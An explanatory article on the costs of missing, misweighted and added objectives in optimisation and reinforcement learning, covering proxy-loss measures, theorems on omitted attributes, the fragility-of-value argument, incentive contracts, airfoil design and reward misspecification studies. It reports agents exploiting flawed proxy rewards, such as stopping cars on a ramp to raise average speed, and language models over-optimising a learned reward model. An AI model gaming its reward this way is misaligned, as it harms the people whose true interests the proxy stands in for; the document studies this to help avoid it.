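# What missing, badly weighted and surplus objectives cost in optimisation and reinforcement learning

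## Objectives, trade-offs and how a loss is measured

Optimisation is the search, among the options open to a designer, for the one that makes some quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. A route planner minimises travel time, a chemical plant maximises yield, and a machine-learning program adjusts millions of internal numbers to reduce an error score. In each case a person chose the objective, and the procedure optimises only that quantity, whether or not it covers everything the person cared about.

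Most practical problems have several objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Its operators want to generate power, supply farmers in the irrigation season and keep the risk of flooding low, but storing water for the farmers through winter and spring raises that risk. Wind farms involve a similar trade-off, because running turbines for maximum power puts more stress on their components and shortens their lives. Engineers commonly combine the objectives into one number. For the reservoir, that might mean a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power output at each time step and a deduction whenever irrigation falls short. They then run the system, watch what it does and adjust the penalties and rewards until the behaviour looks acceptable.

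That single number stands in for the true utility, which is how good an outcome is by everything the designer cares about, written down or not. The objective the system receives instead is called a proxy. Everyday proxies include test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth (2026), examines when maximising a proxy does harm.

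Neth describes the state of the world as a list of numerical features and the true utility as a function of all of them. A subset proxy leaves out at least one of those features, typically because it is hard to measure. A proxy can also include every feature but weight them wrongly. For example, if the true utility is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, a designer may settle for x + y. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls this a tradeoff proxy. It rises whenever any one of the valued attributes rises, as the true utility does, but it may trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate. Sometimes the proxy shares no features with the true utility, and the designer relies on a correlation between the two.

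All of this assumes that a true utility function exists and determines how much of one good is worth how much of another, even if nobody can write it down. In practice, researchers can calculate a loss exactly only in worked examples and simulations, where they have chosen the true utility themselves. Elsewhere they have to estimate the loss.

### Four designs and two objectives

Suppose a designer has four candidate designs and scores each on two objectives, with higher scores better on both.

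| Design | First objective | Second objective | Designs that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | none |
| B | 4 | 4 | none |
| C | 0 | 10 | none |
| D | 3 | 3 | B |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because B scores 4 and D scores 3 on both objectives. In every other pair, each option is better on one objective, so neither dominates. For example, A beats B on the first objective and loses on the second.

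The Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of objective values of the options that no other option dominates. Here it consists of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the scores of A, B and C. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) call the designs the "Pareto set" and their scores the "Pareto front". The distinction matters when two different designs have the same scores.

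With a single objective, one of any two options scores higher or they tie. With two objectives, dominance settles only one of the six comparisons in the table. To choose among A, B and C, the designer has to add a judgement about how much of one objective is worth how much of the other. A scalarisation is any rule that turns the scores into one number, and it builds in such a judgement. If the rule is to add the scores, A and C tie at 10, B gets 8 and D gets 6. If the rule is to take the weaker score, B comes first with 4, D gets 3, and A and C get 0.

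Both rules rank B above D, but they disagree about almost everything else. The second rule ranks D above A, even though A is on the front and D is not. Being on the front means only that no available design does better on one score without doing worse on the other, so a designer with firm views may still find some points on the front worthless. The choice of rule also matters because no weighted sum of the two scores puts B first, whatever the weights.

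### Trade-offs and waste

Moving from D to B gains a point on each objective, so the gap between them is waste that a better search or longer training might remove. Moving from B to A gains 6 points on the first objective but loses 4 on the second, which is a real trade-off. No optimisation method can remove it, because no design in the table scores 10 on the first objective and 4 on the second. Economists make much the same distinction between productive efficiency, where nobody can make more of one good without making less of another, and allocative efficiency, where the mix of goods is also the one people want.

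The two losses are easy to confuse when someone adds an objective to a working system and performance drops. If the system moves from A to D after the change, its first score falls by 7. Six of those points are the trade-off for reaching B, where the second score is 4 points higher than at A. The seventh point is lost with no gain in return, and the second score rises by only 3 points instead of 4. An engineer who blames the new objective for the whole drop will remove it, even though part of the drop comes from the training.

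A front also depends on which options are available. If someone invents a design that scores (10, 4), it dominates both A and B, and the trade-off between them disappears. The claim that no method removes the trade-off applies to choosing among a fixed set of options, and engineering often enlarges that set.

For large problems nobody knows the true front, so researchers compare the sets of solutions that different methods find. They often use hypervolume, which is the size of the region of objective values that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With the reference point (−1, −1), A covers a rectangle of 11 by 1 and B covers a square of 5 by 5. These overlap in a strip of area 5, so the hypervolume of the two together is 11 + 25 − 5 = 31. Adding D doesn't change the hypervolume, because its square lies inside B's.

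Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, explain the measure's popularity mainly by a property they call strict monotonicity, meaning that if one set of solutions dominates another, the dominating set always has the larger hypervolume. The measure's weakness is its sensitivity to the reference point. If that point is moved to (0, 0), A's rectangle has no height, so A contributes nothing and the hypervolume of the pair falls from 31 to 16. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns of this sensitivity and places the reference point a tenth of each objective's range beyond the worst value among the non-dominated solutions, which for the front A, B, C gives exactly (−1, −1). Even with a sensible reference point, hypervolume scores a set of solutions as a whole and doesn't show which one the designer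 would want.

### What a proxy costs

Neth defines two measures of the damage, both based on the true utility of the option that scores highest on the proxy.

- Ideal proxy loss = the best attainable true utility − the true utility that the proxy delivers.
- Actual proxy loss = the true utility at the start − the true utility that the proxy delivers.

The ideal loss is never negative, because no attainable outcome is better than the best one. It is also at least as large as the actual loss, because the starting state is attainable. The actual loss can be negative, which means that optimising the proxy left the designer better off than doing nothing.

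In Neth's example, someone cares equally about happiness x and beauty y, so the true utility is x + y. Limited resources allow only states with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The best attainable state splits the resources evenly, with x = y ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy reduces y to 0 and raises x to about 4.25, which gives a true utility of about 4.25. The ideal proxy loss is the difference between the two true utilities, about 2.4.

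The actual loss depends on the starting point. Optimising the proxy from (3, 3), where true utility is 6, lowers true utility by about 1.75, while optimising it from (2, 2), where true utility is 4, raises it by about 0.25. The proxy, the end state and the ideal loss are the same in both cases. Two studies of the same system can therefore both be correct when one reports an improvement over the starting point and the other reports a shortfall against the optimum.

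Measuring what the proxy leaves out takes resources. Neth notes that finding and maximising the true utility is worthwhile as long as the utility given up to do so does not exceed the ideal proxy loss, which is 2.4 units in the example. These units depend on the scale of the utility function. Multiplying the function by ten leaves every choice and the sign of every loss unchanged but makes each loss ten times as large, so loss figures from two studies with different utility scales are not directly comparable.

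Options that tie for the highest proxy score may differ in true utility, and Neth suggests taking the worst of them. Both definitions also assume that the optimiser reaches the highest proxy score. Real optimisers often stop short, which can lead to a better result. If a design's true utility is the lower of its two scores and the proxy is the first score alone, a thorough search ends at A, with a true utility of 0, while a poor search that gets stuck at D achieves a true utility of 3.

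### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state, meaning the current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which may involve chance. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025). With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 make a return of 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return or, in the undiscounted form used in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the highest expected sum of rewards.

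In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the proxy. A designer who cares about several things can add them up inside the reward, as in the reservoir example, or keep them separate. If they are separate, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step, one per objective, and each policy has a list of expected returns. Dominance and the Pareto front then apply to policies just as they do to designs. Hayes and colleagues point out that two policies often can't be compared when there are several rewards, as they always can with one, so the notion of "the optimal policy" is incomplete until someone says how to weigh the objectives.

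If A and C are two policies, an agent can toss a fair coin at the start of each run to decide which to follow. Its expected returns are then (5, 5), which dominates B. Whether B belongs on the front therefore depends on whether the goal is a good average over many runs. For a power company it may be. Hayes and colleagues observe that medical patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and a patient undergoes the treatment only once.

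### Three errors

A designer can leave out an objective that matters. Suppose again that a design is only as good as its weaker score and that the current design is D. If the system receives only the first score as its proxy, it moves to A. The true utility of A is 0, while the best attainable is 4, at B, so the ideal proxy loss is 4 and the actual loss is 3. If the true utility is instead the sum of the scores, the same omission does no harm, because A has a utility of 10, which no design exceeds, and the designer gains 4 over D. The harm from an omission depends on the true utility and on what is attainable, and there are theorems on when it must occur.

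A designer can also list the right objectives but set the wrong exchange rate between them. Cross and colleagues give the example of a true utility of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b. Of the four designs, C scores highest on the proxy, with 20. Its true utility is 10, against 20 for A, so choosing C loses half of the attainable value, though it is still one point better than D, whose true utility is 9. None of the loss is waste, because a tradeoff proxy that is fully maximised never ends on a dominated option. The option that dominates it would score higher on the proxy as well. The result can still be bad for one of the objectives. Cross and colleagues describe an automated restaurant whose objectives are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some exchange rates, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction completely.

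A subset proxy lacks even that guarantee. If a fifth design scored (10, 3), a proxy made of the first score alone would rate it equal to A. The system might then choose A and lose three points on the second score without gaining any on the first.

The remaining error is to add an objective that works against the aim. Suppose the designer cares only about the first score but adds the second with weight w, hoping it will help the search. Adding a reward for this purpose is common in reinforcement learning, where it is called reward shaping, because an agent that rarely receives the main reward has little to learn from. Of the four designs, A now scores 10 and C scores 10w. For any weight below 1, the system still chooses A and the addition is harmless. As soon as w exceeds 1, the system switches to C and the true utility drops from 10 to 0. Small trials at low weights would not reveal this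 drop.

An added objective can lower the main score and still serve the overall aim. For example, a penalty on mechanical stress reduces the power a wind farm produces, but the operator may save more on repairs than they lose in revenue.

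## Deciding which values to include, and what a missing one costs

No designer can write down everything that matters, so designers must choose which values to leave out of the proxy. On a pessimistic view, they can omit very few, because leaving out just one may ruin the result. *Value is Fragile*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2009), is the best-known statement of this view.

### The fragility argument

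Yudkowsky imagines minds that share nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not the facts those feelings are about, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would destroy almost all value, but not that this is true of every value.

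Yudkowsky argues that even if an intelligent system noticed that it lacked a value, that value would give it no reason to change, because it evaluates any change to its goals by the goals it already has. He also doubts that boredom would emerge just because variety is useful. Most optimisers would explore only while exploring improved their results, and then repeat the best option they had found.

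As with the four designs, the harm depends on how values combine. If they add up, a world without variety loses only the value of variety. The cases also assume a system powerful enough to push the world to an extreme.

Cross and colleagues formalise part of the argument by asking how closely a proxy must match the true utility to be safe. They show that if the space of states and the true utility are both bounded and continuous, a proxy can match the true utility closely on all but an arbitrarily small share of states and still lead a strong optimiser to the worst possible state. They construct such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the true utility at its lowest point. In a simpler example, a system controls two railway switches and agrees with its operators about three of the four settings, but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which the trains collide. These results show that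 catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one, and Cross and colleagues concede that their spiked proxy is not natural.

Leaving a value out is a more specific error than a spike, and it has its own theorems.

### Why optimisation drains the omitted values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a four-part model that describes the world with L numbers, called attributes, each of which people would like to be higher.

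- The true utility U is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
- A state s is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0. The cost function C is also continuous and rises strictly with every attribute, so more of anything uses up resources.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.
- The proxy is a continuous function of only J attributes, where J is less than L, and it rises strictly with each of them.

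The optimising system, which they call the robot, gradually moves the world through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value. They assume nothing else about its route. Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y is a small case of this model, with L = 2, J = 1, C = 2ˣ + 2ʸ − 20 and both lower bounds at 0.

Theorem 1 is that if the world settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose some omitted attribute ended above its bound. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on a listed attribute. So the supposed final state did not have the highest proxy value. In Neth's example, at the state (4, 2), lowering y from 2 to 1 frees enough resources to raise x from 4 to about 4.17. The proxy gains 0.17 and the true utility loses 0.83, but the robot makes the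 trade because y is not in the proxy.

The proof assumes that all attributes draw on the same resources. If an omitted attribute uses none of them, or rises along with a listed one, reducing it does not improve the robot's objective.

Theorem 1 describes only the final state, and true utility can rise before the robot gets there. If the robot starts from (3, 3) and uses up spare resources before it cuts y, it first raises x until it reaches about (3.58, 3), and true utility rises from 6 to 6.58. After that, every gain in x requires cutting y. True utility is back to 6 at (4, 2), and cutting the last 2 units of y adds only a quarter of a unit to x, so true utility ends at 4.25. From (2, 2), true utility rises from 4 to 6 at (4, 2), then falls to 4.25.

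Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation system. True utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

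Suppose the four scores start at 1, 5, 5 and 7, in the order above, for a total of 18, and none can go below 0. Maximising revenue plus engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to 0. True utility falls to about 14.1, so the actual proxy loss is about 3.9. The best attainable total is 20, with 5 on each attribute, so the ideal proxy loss is about 5.9.

### When the loss has no limit

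In both examples the lower bounds limit the damage. Theorem 2 covers very low bounds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation u-costly if pursuing the proxy to its limit brings true utility down to u or below. Their condition is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.

A set of this kind is compact if it is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and bounded. Boundedness is the more important property here, because it means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. The condition does not include the lower bounds, so it also covers states in which some attributes are very negative.

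By Theorem 2, the condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every subset proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the lower bound of k is below B.

The proof that compactness leads to harm starts with the set of feasible states whose true utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the robot can slightly lower the omitted attribute k and raise a listed attribute, provided k is above its lower bound. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with a true utility of at least u, so a robot that maximises the proxy must end up where true utility is below u. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a route along which the proxy rises as far as possible while true utility keeps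 returning to u or more.

In Neth's happiness and beauty example, maximising x pushes true utility below 4 if the lower bound of y is below about −0.26, and below 0 if that bound is below about −4.32. With a low enough bound, maximising the same proxy can reduce true utility by any amount.

Neth also gives a case where the condition fails. True utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Lowering x by one unit always allows the robot to raise y by one unit, which is worth twice as much. The robot can continue this trade indefinitely without reducing true utility, so leaving x out does no harm.

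Diminishing returns make the condition more likely to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Compactness follows if U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute; if the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive number; and if each sensitivity never rises as its attribute grows, and shrinks towards zero. The robot then keeps spending resources on a listed attribute even as each unit adds less and less utility.

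### Neth's objections and two balance conditions

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain the harm proxies cause. The theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound of some omitted attribute is low enough, and in a real case it may not be. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, yet maximising x from (2, 2) improves the outcome, because beauty can't fall below 0.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong a condition, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility never falls below some level m, the set of feasible states with utility of at least m includes every feasible state. That set extends without limit towards lower values of the attributes, so it isn't compact. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states in the same order. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32) and maximising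 x still leads to the corner where y = 0, so the proxy fails as before even though the compactness condition no longer holds.

The first objection leaves the theorem intact but limits what a designer can conclude from it. The second arises because Theorem 2 is about unlimited losses, which are impossible if utility has a lower bound, so the theorem has to exclude such utility functions. For most engineering decisions, it is enough to know whether optimising the proxy will leave true utility short of the best outcome or below its starting point, and Neth offers a separate condition for each.

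The condition he calls Minimal Balance concerns the best outcome:

1. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy reduces every omitted attribute to its minimum.
2. By Minimal Balance, every state with the highest attainable true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum.
3. Maximising the proxy therefore never leads to a best state, and the ideal proxy loss is positive.

The happiness and beauty example meets this condition, because beauty is about 3.32 in the best state. The condition can fail even when the omitted attribute matters. Neth changes the constraint to 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the true utility to x + 2y. People still want more of x, but raising it now uses so much of the 20 available that x is 0 in the best state, so a proxy that omits x and includes only y still reaches that state.

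Actual Balance concerns the starting point:

1. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy reduces every omitted attribute to its minimum.
2. By Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and every attainable state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start.
3. Maximising the proxy therefore ends below the starting point, and the actual proxy loss is positive.

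No state with y = 0 has a true utility above about 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for the starting state (3, 3), where true utility is 6, and fails for (2, 2), where true utility is 4. Neth thinks the condition is plausible in many real situations because the present state of the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department could publish more papers by accepting slightly less significant ones, but if their significance fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for it.

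The balance conditions also assume less about the utility function. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so neither needs a unit of utility.

Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since its second premise is that losing some attribute altogether would make things worse. It is still useful because the designer can ask, for each omitted attribute, whether things would be worse than today if that attribute fell as low as it could while the listed ones rose as high as they could. If so for any of them, fully maximising a fixed proxy will do harm. The argument doesn't show how soon the harm would come, because Theorem 1 applies only to the final state.

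### Freezing the omitted values or changing the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work in their model if U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. The recommender with starting scores of 1, 5, 5 and 7 shows what each remedy can achieve.

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any omitted attribute. The designer defines the proxy as the true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the recommender, diversity stays at 5 and well-being at 7, which leaves 26 of the 100 units of resources for revenue and engagement. The best split gives each about 3.6, and total utility rises from 18 to 19.2. It can't reach 20 because the robot may not move resources away from well-being.

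This is difficult because the robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate this by limiting a system's overall effect on the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing so reliably will remain hard.

Designers can also revise the proxy as the world changes. In the model, a person inspects the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Inspection alone does not guarantee a benefit, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on a listed one before anyone can react. The only safe choice is then to switch the robot off immediately, which gains nothing.

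Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only as much as raising the proxy requires. The designer includes in the proxy the J attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive and holds the others constant in the formula, though the robot may still change them. By Theorem 3, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its starting state. Resources then move from attributes where they add little utility to attributes where they add more.

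In the recommender, an attribute with score s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.5 for revenue, 0.1 for engagement and for diversity, and about 0.07 for well-being. Revenue has the highest sensitivity, so a proxy with room for only one attribute should include revenue. But if the designer never updated that proxy, the robot would eventually raise revenue to 10 and reduce every other attribute to 0. The guarantee therefore also requires that the robot change the world only a little between inspections.

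Theorem 3 guarantees an improvement but not the best outcome. Combining both remedies, as in Proposition 5, does reach it. At each inspection, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds all the others fixed. In the recommender, the most sensitive attribute is revenue, which starts at 1, and the least sensitive is well-being, which starts at 7. The robot moves both to 5, which reaches the optimum of 20 in one round.

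More generally, if two sensitivities differ, the robot can raise true utility by moving resources from the less sensitive attribute to the more sensitive one. It can keep raising true utility until all the sensitivities are equal and no resources are idle. Because U is concave and C is convex, that state is optimal.

Neth objects that this remedy needs the same information whose absence led the designer to use a proxy. In the recommender example, the optimum came from including community well-being, the attribute that was hardest to measure. The designer also has to know how much each attribute currently adds to true utility, and the robot has to hold constant attributes that perhaps nobody can measure. Using several proxies together helps only with values that at least one of them captures. However, sensitivities describe the current state, so the designer needs to know only what matters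 most now, not what would matter in every possible world.

### Stopping early

Neth considers a less demanding approach, in which the designer runs the best available proxy, stops when true utility starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. The designer only needs a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling. In the happiness and beauty example, starting from (2, 2) and stopping at the peak gains 2 units instead of 0.25. Starting from (3, 3), it gains about 0.58 instead of losing 1.75, again if the robot uses up spare resources first.

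The proxy keeps rising to the end, so it can't be used to detect when true utility peaks. Someone has to judge true utility separately, which is hard if the omitted values are difficult to measure or the damage is delayed. True utility might also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while optimising the proxy is still doing good. If true utility falls from the first step, stopping limits the loss but produces no gain. Stopping also requires a system that lets people switch it off.

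Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also find that limited optimisation can be better than full optimisation. In their opening comparison, a humanoid robot that takes random actions falls over, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels of performance.

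Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes will provably produce a catastrophe. To prevent this through the objective alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An objective learned from a set of human choices, for example, can't contain more bits of information about people's preferences than it takes to store those choices. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount, which designers still have to find, avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes.

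Cross and colleagues suggest building the limit into the system, and point to quantilizers, which choose from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer may still choose a harmful action, but it doesn't always steer towards the one state where the proxy is highest.

### Workers and measured tasks

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts long before the work on AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

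Suppose that one more unit of effort on basic skills is worth B₁ to the school, and one more unit on higher-order thinking is worth B₂. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces d units of effort on thinking skills. If tests measure basic skills perfectly and thinking skills not at all, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α = B₁ − d × B₂.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive d from the teacher's costs of effort. The formula assumes that teachers put some effort into thinking skills without extra pay. With B₁ = B₂ = 1, it gives these results:

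| How the two kinds of effort interact | d | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 0 | 1 |
| Each unit displaces half a unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each unit displaces a full unit | 1 | 0 |
| Each unit encourages half a unit | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Noisy tests and a teacher who dislikes risk bring the bonus closer to zero. The second and third rows resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which listed and omitted attributes compete for resources. In the last row, work on basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, so the lack of a measure for thinking skills is a reason to reward basic skills more.

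Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that paying no bonus can be best. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and gives good advice. Suppose the job is worthless without that care, and the contractor finds effort on speed and effort on care equally tiring. Any bonus for speed then draws all the effort away from care, so a fixed wage is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. A fixed wage works because people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide that work as instructed. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does nothing when it has no objective, so it has no equivalent of a fixed wage.

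Employers can also restrict competing activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict more rules for an official on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. Another solution is to reward the missing value through ownership. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to franchisees also owning the restaurant's long-term value, which gives them a reason not to sacrifice it for quick sales. The comparison fits their theory but doesn't measure how much harm a sales bonus would have done to the company-owned restaurants.

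When tasks can be separated, their model favours giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak incentives. A school, for example, could have different teachers for basic skills and higher-order thinking. This may be impossible in a factory that pays by the piece, because the person who makes each item also decides how much care to take over it.

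## What missing objectives have cost in practice

The theorems on missing objectives apply to a model in which the true utility is known. Engineers have run into the same problem in systems they can measure, and aircraft design is an early, clear example.

### A wing tuned for one flight condition

An aircraft's wing works at a range of lift coefficients, which measure how much lift it produces for its size and airspeed. In 1987 Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at MIT, used traditional methods to design the airfoil (wing section) of the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998), he tried to improve it by computer. The program could vary up to 40 shape parameters to minimise drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, within limits on thickness, edge angles and pitching moment (the tendency of the wing to twist its nose up or down).

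Drag at that condition fell from about 0.0099 to 0.0084. Drela puts the reduction at 13%, but the two figures imply about 15%. Drag improved only in a narrow range around 1.25, and that range shrank as the program was given more parameters. Outside it, the new section did worse than the original.

The cause was a bump that the program had added to the wing. Air flowing over this wing detaches from the surface and reattaches further back, trapping a small bubble of stagnant air that creates drag. The bump filled the bubble at a lift coefficient of 1.25, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump itself and formed a larger bubble. At higher lift, friction drag rose early and the wing soon stalled. The search had worked correctly and lowered drag at 1.25, but the objective omitted drag at all the other lift coefficients at which the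 aircraft would fly.

Drela next minimised a weighted average of drag at two lift coefficients, 1.0 and 1.5. The program produced two bumps, and the section was still worse in practice than the original. With six lift coefficients between 0.8 and 1.6, it produced six bumps. This section was slightly better than the original over the lower part of the range, apart from the gaps between bumps, but its shape would have been hard to build.

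The second study used the RAE-2822, an airfoil for speeds near that of sound, where shock waves add drag. Optimising it for Mach 0.74, or 74% of the speed of sound, removed the shock wave and cut drag from 0.0178 to 0.0112, a 37% reduction. But drag increased considerably at lower speeds and climbed steeply above Mach 0.74. Adding Mach 0.68 to the objective gave no improvement above Mach 0.74. Drela then optimised for four speeds from Mach 0.68 to 0.76, with the most weight on the highest. The result looked like an attractive improvement on the original, though it had a thin trailing edge and a hollow on the underside.

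The extra conditions can increase drag at the design point. The first optimised section had the lowest drag the search could find at Mach 0.74, so a section that must also do well at three other speeds can at best match it there. Computing time also grows in proportion to the number of conditions. Drela concludes that this number must rise roughly in proportion to the number of shape parameters, because each new parameter lets the program exploit finer details that help only at the sampled conditions. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes another fix, minimising drag at the design speed while capping it at one other speed, which produced low-drag sections without the usual penalty at lower speeds.

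### Agents that grew more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for the same kind of failure in reinforcement learning. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulations, trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents on a true reward they had also written. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

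| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Abrupt drop |
| Epidemic | Penalty on health costs too small | No drop |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Abrupt drop |
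| River game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No drop |
| River game | Penalty for shooting in place of points | No drop |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of total cost | Drop, but not abrupt |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights caused a drop, compared with four of the five that left out, replaced or narrowed a measure. Nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a general rate.

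In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which briefly slowed the traffic behind them. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic no longer had to slow down. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck.

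The epidemic agent chose how strict social distancing rules should be. Its proxy counted intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both measures low. But the agent imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues judged politically costly.

In the glucose simulation, larger networks gave patients more insulin and so reduced their risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. The extra insulin still cost more than it saved. The researchers chose total cost as the true reward to represent a patient with little money, and a richer patient might prefer the larger networks' treatment.

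An omission did no harm in the river game. The true reward was the game score, but the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints.

The result can also depend on how an agent becomes more capable. With the river-game proxy that underweighted smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it.

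### The rise and fall of the true score

Developers of language models often use a learned proxy. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then optimise the language model's answers for a high score from the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this optimisation can go before the answers get worse.

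"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead of people, because buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on 90,000 of them. The gold score served as the true utility and a smaller model's score as the proxy.

Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. The gold score R, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

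- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α sets how fast the score rises at first and β sets how fast the losses build up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 147 answers per question, and returns to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million.

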